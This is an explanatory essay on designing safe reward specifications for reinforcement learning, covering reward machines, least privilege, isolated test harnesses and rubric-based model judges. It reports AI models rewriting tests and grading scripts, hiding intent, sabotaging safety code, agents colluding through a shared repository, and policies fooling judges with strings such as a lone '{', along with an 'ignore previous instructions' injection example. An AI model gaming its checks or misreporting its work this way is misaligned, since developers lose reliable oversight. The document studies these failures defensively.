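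Instead of the flawed bonus, the robot then gets 0.99 for a pick-up, loses 0.01 for each further step of carrying and loses 1 for a drop. These amounts cancel exactly when discounted over a full loop, so the robot is still encouraged early but gains nothing by repeating the pick-up.

### An objective language that guarantees the best answer

Disciplined convex programming offers a stronger guarantee, but for a different kind of optimizer, a numerical solver that chooses the best values for a set of variables. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. *Disciplined Geodesically Convex Programming* (2024) explains that in a convex problem, any solution better than its neighbours is the best overall, so a solver can't get stuck in a worse one.

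Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is convex is NP-hard, as *Polyhedral approximation in mixed-integer convex optimization* (2016) notes, so there is probably no efficient method. Grant, Boyd and Ye avoided the problem in 2006 by restricting the language. The user builds an objective from a library of functions whose shape is known, using rules that preserve convexity. For example, the sum of two convex functions is convex, and so is their maximum. Software can quickly check that the objective follows the rules and then convert the problem into a form that a solver accepts.

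Suppose a warehouse owner wants to put a charging station where its total distance from three docks is smallest. Each distance is convex and so is their sum, so the software accepts the objective. If the owner adds that the station must be at least five metres from the fire exit, the software rejects the problem, because the permitted area now has a hole in it and a solver could get stuck on the wrong side of it.

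The rules also reject some convex functions, just as Turner's rules reject some programs that terminate. *The DCP ruleset*, part of the manual for the modelling tool CVX, gives the example of `sqrt(x^2 + 1)`, which CVX rejects even though it accepts the same function written as `norm([x 1])`.

The guarantee of finding the optimum also helps expose flaws in the objective. If the author forgot to rule out the main walkway and the best spot is in the middle of it, the solver will put the station there the first time it runs, and the author can see the mistake and correct it. No stronger solver can later find a higher-scoring exploit, because the first one already found the optimum. In reinforcement learning, a policy can look fine for months until a better optimizer finds a worse policy that scores higher.

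This benefit doesn't carry over to most training, because even a simple reward usually gives a non-convex problem when the variables are the weights of a neural network. Users of disciplined convex programming have also wanted more power. *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (2025) lists a series of extensions. The latest covers general nonlinear problems, where a solver may again stop at a solution that isn't the best.

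### Goals that a Markov reward cannot express

Under the rule of least power, a designer chooses the weakest language that is adequate, and so needs to know what each language can't express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a Markov reward can express. One of the tasks is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes exactly the four policies that do this better than all the others.

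For example, a robot might pass two junctions on every trip. It may keep left at both or right at both, but a mixture causes traffic jams. Under a single Markov reward, if both consistent policies earn the maximum, then left and right must be equally good at each junction, so a mixed policy earns the maximum too. A reward machine solves this with two extra states that record the first turn. Another solution is to use several Markov rewards and require each to reach a threshold, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

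Some of the counterexamples are less natural. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one requires the reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches. Few reward authors would need to do that. However, Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward.

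They also found that an algorithm can efficiently decide whether any Markov reward expresses a given task, and construct the reward if one exists. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action. This result favours weak languages, because an author can test whether the language is adequate before using it, at least for a finite environment with known transition probabilities. The answer may not hold in other environments, since for some tasks a suitable reward exists in each of two environments but no single reward works in both.

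Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a higher standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. Their reason is that training seldom finds the best policy. By this standard, Markov rewards fail at most tasks of three kinds:

| Kind of task | Warehouse example |
|---|---|
| Several objectives, unless a weighted sum combines them | Avoid wet floors first, and only then maximise deliveries |
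| Aversion to risk | Prefer a certain 5 deliveries to an even chance of 11 or none |
| Tasks about what the robot could do | Always be able to return to the charger |

The first result is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty for wet floors ranks all the deterministic policies correctly. The ranking fails for policies that act at random, because some of them make more deliveries at a tiny extra risk of a wet floor. An author who can tolerate that risk doesn't need a more expressive language. The third kind is harder to approximate, because two robots may follow the same route when only one of them could have turned back.

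*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, again by which rankings of policies each can express. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but reward machines and LTL can each express objectives that the other can't. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of touching a wet floor at each step will almost certainly touch one eventually, so over an endless run the LTL formula `G (not wet)` gives it a value of 0 and a perfectly careful robot a value of 1. A discounted reward machine can't produce that jump, because a tiny change in behaviour changes the value only slightly. On the other hand, a formula is either true or false of a run, so if nothing in the environment is random, no formula can rank a delivery in 20 steps above one in 40 and both above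 no delivery.

The rule of least power assumes that an author can rank the candidate languages, but if two are adequate and neither can express everything the other can, there may be no weakest one to choose. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 languages they compared are too hard to optimise in general, but they did not study how the difficulty of optimisation rises with expressive power.

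### Formulas that no fixed amount of practice can guarantee

For discounted rewards, some algorithms come with a guarantee called probably approximately correct learning. The user picks a tolerance and an acceptable chance of failure. With at most that chance of failure, the algorithm finds a policy within the tolerance of the best, after a number of steps that doesn't depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) can have this guarantee only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Deliver within 200 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver" does not.

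The argument uses a robot in a lift with two unlabelled buttons. Each press of the first button takes the robot to the dock with a small probability *p*, and each press of the second takes it to a locked basement with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that keeps pressing the first button eventually reaches the dock with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the second never does. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 presses give only about a 1% chance of learning which button is which. For any number of presses the algorithm allows, a small enough *p* makes it unlikely to learn this.

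A discounted reward avoids the problem partly because it is a less demanding objective. With a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and a discount factor of 0.99, the right button is worth only about 0.0001, so the loss from picking the wrong one is within most error tolerances. The learning guarantee holds, but the package may never be delivered, even if the author wanted it delivered eventually.

More information about the environment can restore the guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) restores it for all LTL formulas if the user supplies one extra parameter of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for reaching a target that needs no such parameter. The algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2,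 then 1/4, then 1/8, and tightens its tolerance at the same rate. With probability 1, it produces only optimal policies from some stage on. But that stage depends on facts about the environment that the user doesn't know, so the user can't tell when to stop training.

A deadline is probably the better solution for the warehouse. It weakens the language of the objective and brings back the guarantee, and most customers want their package by some date anyway.

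### Machines written by language models

Few people want to write reward machines by hand, and language models can now do it for them. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a machine from a task description and an image, along with Python code that detects the events. Another model criticises the draft, and a person may approve or correct it. A policy trained with a machine that GPT-4o wrote learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond in a game like Minecraft. The same training method made little progress without the machine.

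That result shows that the machine helped with learning, but not that it was correct. To check correctness, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had various models write machines and event-detecting code for 1,000 tasks, and had another language model judge the results. Larger models did better, and one model was better at writing machines than the event-detecting code. The researchers leave formal verification of the machines to future work.

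In a more exact check, Parac and colleagues tested whether machines written by a language model would give the same rewards as experts' reference machines for every possible sequence of events. An algorithm can decide this for any two finite machines, though not for two arbitrary Python functions. The machines matched in 114 of 120 runs. In the other six, the model's machine was malformed, an error that software can catch before training. When the model received the experts' list of events and had to write only the machine, all 120 matched.

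Parac and colleagues trained policies with the expert-written machines, using a vision model to detect the events in images. In all 12 tasks, these policies beat ones trained with the same kind of model judging the whole task. In one task, where the agent had to visit six objects in a set order of colours, it succeeded 98% of the time with the machine and almost never without it. Some of this advantage probably comes from memory, because the machine tracks which objects the agent has visited and passes this information to the policy.

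The tasks in this comparison were each a sentence long, and an expert had already written a reference machine for each one. An author who relies on a language model because no expert is available has no such reference. The author could still search the model's machine for cycles that yield reward, which would catch the pick-up loop but not a machine that correctly expresses the wrong task.

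## Limiting what a reward program can read and write

Searching a reward machine for rewarded loops is useful only if the same machine runs during training. If the policy can edit the machine's table or change the events it reads, the analysis no longer applies. Advocates of least authority therefore look at access first. They consider even a one-line string comparison a poor objective if the policy can overwrite the answer key, but they may accept a long Python program that can only read a finished record and return a number.

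### From least privilege to capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. Under least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so a mistake in the rules usually blocks something legitimate, and people soon notice. Under least common mechanism, users should share as little machinery as possible, since anything they share may carry information between them.

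*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission from authority. Suppose Bob has no permission to write to the password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob then has authority over the file, but a list of his permissions would not show this.

How much authority a program needs depends partly on how it learns what to work on. Miller compares two Unix commands that copy a file:

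```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

`cp` receives two names, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. For `cat`, the command shell opens the two files and passes on access to those two only, so `cat` needs no other access to the file system. (In practice, Unix gives both programs all of the user's authority anyway.)

Object-capability systems apply the `cat` approach everywhere. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives access to it. A program starts with the references its creator gave it. After that, it can gain access only to things it creates or to things for which another program passes it a reference that program already holds. If no chain of references leads from the policy's code to the test files, nothing that code does can change them.

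This kind of analysis works even for Turing-complete programs. Predicting whether a program will ever pass on a reference is intractable in general, but tracing the references gives an upper limit on what the program could affect. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the limit holds whatever the program does. Like Turner's rule for recursion, the limit can be too cautious, because it includes access that the program would never use.

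The choice of language still matters in one respect, because some languages let a program gain access that nobody gave it. A C++ program can turn an integer into a memory address and so create references it was never given. An ordinary Python function can import a module that opens files. Miller would remove such features and leave the language Turing-complete. Without that change, a Python reward function needs a sandbox, where the operating system blocks everything the function doesn't need. The Lean reward function from the section on total languages gets this protection from its type, because a function from a list of events to a number can't open a file.

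### What the warehouse reward needs

The warehouse reward only needs to read the record of a finished run and return a number. Any further access gives the policy more opportunities to interfere with the reward, or makes the reward less predictable.

If the reward program reads the robot's live log, the robot may be able to change an entry after driving through a puddle. A sealed record, which the simulator writes and the robot cannot edit, prevents this. But the robot could still cover its floor sensor during the run, and the simulator would then record a false reading.

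The reward program should return its score directly to the training software. If it writes scores to a folder that other reward programs also read, one run can affect another run's rewards.

A reward program that reads the computer's clock may give the same record different scores at different times. If the task has a deadline, the record can include simulated time instead. Scores may also vary if the program consults a web page, because the page may change and the policy may be able to edit it. Network access also gives a faulty program a way to leak confidential tests. A checker that compares answers needs the reference answers, but the policy and its code do not.

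### A coding task before and after

Suppose a policy has to write `sort_parcels`, a function that sorts parcels by weight, and its reward depends on unit tests. Each unit test runs the function on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A simple design keeps the solution and the tests in one folder:

```python
def reward(folder):
    result = subprocess.run(["pytest", folder])
    return 1 if result.returncode == 0 else 0
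```

`pytest` is a program that runs tests and exits with code 0 if they all pass. If the policy can write to the folder that contains the tests, it can edit them. Making the test files read-only helps, but `pytest` still loads the solution into the same process as the tests, so the policy partly controls the process that produces the exit code. The policy's code may be able to read the expected answers or interfere with how they are compared with the solution's output.

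A safer design separates the policy's code from the comparison:

```python
def reward(solution, cases, run_isolated):
    if not cases:
        raise ValueError("no test cases")
    for given, expected in cases:
        answer = run_isolated(solution, given)
        if answer != expected:
            return 0
    return 1
```

Here `solution` is the text of the policy's code, and `cases` is a list of inputs with their expected answers, stored where the policy cannot reach them. For each case, `run_isolated` starts a new sandbox that contains only the solution and that case's input. The sandbox has no network access, and `run_isolated` stops the code after a fixed number of steps. It returns the answer as plain data, such as JSON, or `None` if the code crashes, runs too long or produces something invalid. Returning an arbitrary Python object would be unsafe, because the object could carry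 code that runs outside the sandbox during the comparison.

The check for an empty list is a fail-safe default. Without it, a missing file of test cases would give every solution full reward, because the loop would have no tests to run.

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, explains that a program can pass on access only along a connection it already has. The only connection between the expected answers and the policy's code runs through `reward` and `run_isolated`, so an auditor can concentrate on those two. `reward` is eight lines long and, apart from the solution, sends only `given` into the sandbox. The sandbox software is much larger, and a bug in it could undo the separation. Starting a sandbox for every test case also takes time, which adds up over millions of solutions.

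### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's improper influence on the process that computes its reward. The agent can change the reward function or the information that the function receives. The warehouse robot tampers with the function if it edits its reward table, and with the input if it covers its floor sensor. Driving to the dock without the package is neither, because the reward process works exactly as its author wrote it. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and exclude it from their definition.

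Their main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. One square stores the reward for each rock and another stores the reward for each diamond, and stepping on either square switches its value between −1 and +1. At first the values mistakenly favour rocks, but the user corrects them if the agent visits. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

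Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases by drawing arrows from each cause to its effects. An agent can have a reason to tamper with the reward function only if a path of arrows leads from its actions, through the function, to its reward. As with Miller's references, the path is necessary for tampering but doesn't guarantee it. Moving the two squares off the grid would remove one path but leave another, because the agent could still keep the mistaken values by avoiding the user.

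Blocking every path by which an agent could alter its reward is harder than setting file permissions. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. The player has permission only to press buttons, but pressing them can give the player authority over the rest of the game, potentially including the score.

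Isolation is also difficult when the user needs to update the reward function during a run. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that evaluates its plans with its current reward function instead of one it may have later. If this agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, so the mistake goes uncorrected. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user's correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

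### Models that changed their tests

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents were not yet capable of serious tampering, but that has changed. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises two accounts that AI companies' researchers published in 2025. At OpenAI, a reasoning model with access to both a program and its tests learned to rewrite grading scripts. Under further training pressure, it kept cheating but hid its intention when writing out its reasoning. At Anthropic, Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later behaved badly in unrelated settings, including by sabotaging safety-related code.

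Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment to study this behaviour. A model must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It can write to the test file and to the solution file, which also contains the numbers and the target. Training rewards it if the tests pass. The researchers separately check its answer against the original puzzle, so they can count how often it passes the tests without solving the puzzle.

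They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. Before applying reinforcement learning to the other models again, they fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated, because o4-mini sometimes cheated without being told to when it could not find an answer. With this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

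The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the check in the test file, which read-only tests would have prevented. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the target to a number it could reach. Read-only tests would not have stopped this, because the target was in the solution file, which the model had to edit. The checker therefore needs its own copy of the problem, like `cases` in the sorting example. Khalifa and colleagues recommend read-only checkers and comparing files before and after each attempt, but did not test how well isolation works.

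The fine-tuning data also mattered. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could still edit the tests but hardly ever cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. Clean data helps, but a developer who relies on it has to find nearly every bad example, while removing write access prevents the model from editing the tests regardless of what it has learned.

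Isolation can also fail through a component that nobody thought of as a communication channel. The outside evaluator METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through a shared software repository during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR also reports that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

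### Isolation does not correct the reward

Protecting a reward program does not correct a wrong formula. The warehouse robot that drops its package earns full reward even if the record is sealed, the table is read-only and the program is perfectly isolated.

Khalifa and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. A language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. The cheating solutions typically contained the visible tests' answers instead of a general method. A model can write such a solution without any forbidden access, so preventing it requires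 better tests.

Bernstein (2007), whose qmail mail server program ran on more than a million servers, objects more broadly in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* that least privilege is "fundamentally wrong" because it limits damage without removing bugs. For example, researchers confined a helper program that looked up internet addresses for the Netscape browser so that it could not read the disk. A bug still let attackers take over the helper and redirect users' connections, so the bug needed fixing anyway.

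Bernstein would instead divide software so that most of it can do no harm even if an attacker controls it completely. For example, a program that converts JPEG images could run with access only to one input image and one output bitmap. An attacker who took it over could choose the bitmap, but whoever made the image could do that anyway.

In the redesigned coding task, the policy's code fits this model because it can only choose its own answers. The comparison cannot fit it, because a policy that controlled the comparison could choose its own score, which the design is meant to prevent. The comparison therefore has to be correct, and isolation helps mainly by keeping it short enough to check.

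Bernstein credits qmail's security record to its small number of bugs. By 2007 he knew of four, none of them a security hole, and nobody had won the prize he offered for finding a security hole. This shows that a careful programmer can write secure software without much help from least privilege, but it is weak evidence about teams that write thousands of reward programs in a hurry. For them, limiting the damage from bugs they haven't found is useful.

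Sassaman and colleagues reply that least privilege should be kept but extended to cover computational power. They point out that Bernstein's own advice, to avoid parsing and keep processes separate, fits this extended principle. Their reading is fair, but it doesn't answer the Netscape example, because a helper with very little computational power can still return the wrong address. A faulty comparison can likewise return 1 instead of 0 with almost no computation.

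## Natural-language rubrics and model judges as objectives

The redesigned coding task works because every test case has an expected output, which a short program can compare with the policy's answer. Many goals have no such expected output. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a language model whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A good answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests an alternative, without frightening the person into stopping the warfarin. There are countless ways to word such an answer, and nobody knows how to write a grammar or a finite-state machine that accepts good answers and rejects the rest.

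A program could check something simpler, such as whether the answer contains the words "bleeding" and "pharmacist" and stays under 200 words. Its author could prove a great deal about that program, but a policy trained on it would learn to include those words regardless of the advice around them. The program would be a precise specification of the wrong goal. People who favour rubrics can therefore accept the rule of least power, because they think nothing weaker than English can adequately specify good medical advice or a helpful reply. A rubric in English also lets the judge apply background knowledge, so a judge would probably give no delivery credit to the empty-handed warehouse robot even though the rubric doesn't mention dropped packages.

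### From criteria to a number

The basic formula is simple. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. A checkable reward is the special case with one criterion, which a program tests. For open questions, they had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, and they gave each of four labels a fixed weight. With those weights, a rubric for the warfarin question might score two answers like this:

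| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | met | met |
| Important: suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Optional: lists signs of internal bleeding | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Pitfall: avoids telling the person to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | met | not met |
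| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 ≈ 0.66 | 2.0 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69 |

The thorough answer scores higher, although following it could cause a stroke. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives a version of the formula with negative weights for undesirable content, but that version produces the same two scores here.

A tool can find this kind of mistake, because the arithmetic is as easy to analyse as a reward machine. Four criteria have 16 combinations of verdicts, and 20 have about a million. Raising the pitfall's weight above 2.0 would rank every answer that avoids the pitfall above every answer that doesn't. But then a blank answer, which contains no dangerous advice, would earn more than half the full reward.

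Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. The judge can mark down the thorough answer regardless of how the weights add up, but the rubric's author no longer has a formula to analyse.

"Rubrics as Rewards" provides the best evidence for rubrics. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, policies trained with rubric-based rewards scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini both computed the training rewards and graded the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain a relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell answers that practitioners had approved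 from altered copies, and they helped the smallest judges most.

### Every judge is its own interpreter

Python can express any computation, but two correct interpreters give the same result for the same program and input. English has no fixed grammar and no agreed rule for getting from a sentence to a verdict, so the answers a rubric will reward depend on the model that reads it, and nobody can work them out from the text. In this sense English is at the far end of the ladder, beyond the Turing-complete languages, even though the halting problem doesn't arise for a judge with a limit on the length of its output, which always stops.

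The grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges show how much interpretation a rubric's author may have to spell out. If a criterion has several parts, the judge must count it as met only if all of them hold. If it lists examples after "such as" or "including", one example is enough. Python's `and` needs no such explanation. Even with these instructions, the most common mistake was to credit a criterion with two required parts when the answer contained only one, which accounted for about a third of the 53,447 wrong credits that the researchers analysed.

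When two judges read the same criterion and the same answer and reach different verdicts, the result is a parser differential. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often candidate judges differed from the majority of a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Each cell gives the figure for medical questions, then for science:

| Judge | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
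|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6%, 93.0% | 4.4%, 4.1% | 3.0%, 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 4.8%, 5.5% | 3.2%, 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | 10.3%, 19.8% | 6.8%, 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9%, 67.5% | 37.1%, 31.0% | 1.0%, 1.5% |

The weaker judges' errors are mostly false positives. Each member of the panel agreed with the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria per question, so they disagreed on roughly one criterion per answer.

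LangSec researchers would compare the two grammars with an algorithm, or generate both parsers from one grammar. Neither is possible with judges, so a developer can only compare them on sample answers, and training then changes the answers. Human experts don't give the rubric a fixed meaning either, because they disagree with one another. The panel's members agreed with experts about as well as experts agree among themselves, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. A "wrong" credit in this research therefore means one that the panel rejects.

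### Answers that work on the judge

A model judge receives the grading instructions, the rubric and the policy's answer as one piece of text. Parameterized queries, the standard defense against SQL injection, fix a query's structure before user input is added, but a language model has no equally firm boundary between instructions and data. An answer can therefore influence the judge without addressing the question.

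*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the policy's answers shrank to phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as matching the reference answer. The researchers then tested ten such strings, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. On one set of questions, the most successful string fooled Llama 3 70B 79.7% of the time and Claude 4 only 4.1% of the time. Larger models were not always harder to fool, since the rate was 70.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

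These judges had the answer key and only had to compare two answers, so a vague rubric did not cause the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained new judges with 20,000 extra examples, each of which was the opening sentence of a solution and was labelled as wrong. The new judges almost never accepted any of the ten strings.

Newer judges still differ sharply in how easily they can be fooled. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. One accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 84.7% of them, and the other never did. Lyu, Zhao and Qin also tested persuasive strings, and one small judge usually accepted a bare statement that the writer's "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct.

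Lyu and colleagues predict which string a policy will exploit first by multiplying the share of the policy's answers that contain the string by the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A string that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time scores 0.012. One that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time scores 0.009, so the policy should exploit the first string sooner. In their main experiment, 12 training runs led to exploitation, and the string with the highest score was exploited first in all 12. The string with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in six.

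They had to plant the strings in the policy's earlier training data because the small model almost never produced them by itself. Without the planted strings, 300 steps of training led to no exploitation. A judge with serious flaws may therefore do no harm in a particular run.

Policies also find exploits that nobody has listed. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone in which agents handle email, calendars and messages. In some tasks the agent has to look up a fact, such as which contact appears in the most calendar events, and send it to the user. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to send increasingly complex code-like text, with nested conditions about attendees and counts but no answer. This overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the messages. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the message's style.

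LangSec suggests a simpler defence for this task. The answer is the name of one contact, so a program could have rejected any answer that wasn't in the user's contact list before a judge read it. The agent succeeded because the reward evaluator accepted arbitrary text when a very weak input language would have been enough.

### Scores that rise while answers get worse

When a policy learns to output a single string, the failure is easy to notice because the policy stops answering questions. Training on a full rubric can fail less visibly. Mahmoud, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as incorrect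 if all three panel models rejected it.

| Judge in training | Incorrect new credits, medical | Incorrect new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak judge, but they were of the same kinds and in much the same proportions. With the weak judge in medicine, larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

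Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The strong judge's run ended at 0.316. A developer using the weak judge could have kept most of the benefit by stopping at the right time, but the training reward kept rising, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a similar split with a different model. GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy's medical answers climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then declined. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training because the stronger one cost 20 times as much.

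Both results could still reflect some unknown difference between the two judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed that doubt by adding known flaws to a judge. One version added 0.5 to the score of any answer that praised itself. Six of their eight runs led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the unaltered judge raised this to 47.4, but training on the judge with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The researchers suspect that the other two runs didn't lead to reward hacking because the policy rarely produced the feature that would have earned the bonus.

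Even if a judge applied every criterion correctly, the rubric could still have gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the strong judge's run with the model they had started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

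The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric lists, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers note that this is a correlation. They didn't test this by training a policy on a rubric with more penalties.

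The judges "without the rubric" also had detailed instructions to rate five qualities, count false claims, and put a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. The study therefore compared two objectives written in English, and the second happened to describe how the trained policy had gone wrong. The comparison shows that the rubrics left out things that many patients would care about. A supporter of rubrics could reply that the rubrics should include them, but nobody in this study trained a policy on the second objective, so its own gaps are unknown.

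### Narrower criteria

One response, from Yang and colleagues, is to drop a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single criterion is a constant target. On science questions, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. Even in the best case, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

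Another is to rewrite the criteria as narrow, checkable claims. Splitting "recommends a scan and explains why" into two criteria, for example, would prevent the most common mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before training begins. Yang and colleagues agree that criteria should ideally be specific to each question and easy to verify, but say such criteria are hard to write for a whole dataset, so generic ones such as "well-organized" end up in the rubrics. A policy can learn to satisfy "well-organized" on every question by opening each answer with a bulleted list.

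However, a rubric writer can use narrow criteria to list the facts that an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. For example, "Contains no medically incorrect statements" can't be split into a finite set of checkable claims. Narrowing a rubric reduces the judge's mistakes, but it may also shift even more weight towards including facts rather than avoiding errors, and lengthen the answers further.

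A program can also do part of the judge's work. In Froger and colleagues' evaluator, ordinary code checks exact items, such as which email the agent replied to, and the order and timing of its actions. A language model judges only free text, such as the body of a message. On 450 hand-labelled runs, this evaluator agreed with the human labels 98% of the time. The same model judging everything agreed 72% of the time, and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures. The runs came from agents doing the benchmark's tasks, so these figures don't show how well the evaluator resists a policy that trains on it. The code-like messages had got past an earlier version of the evaluator through the free text.

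*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that trained on a mixture of tasks, using checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

### Converting free text to a closed vocabulary

A more radical approach stops free text from reaching the model that acts on it. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, designed it for personal assistants that negotiate with other companies' agents, for example to book a trip. It has three steps:

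1. A language model converts the incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as `star_rating` and `price_per_night`.
2. An ordinary program removes any field that isn't in the vocabulary and any value of the wrong type or outside the permitted set.
3. The program replaces names that nobody could list in advance with labels. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as `hotel_3`.

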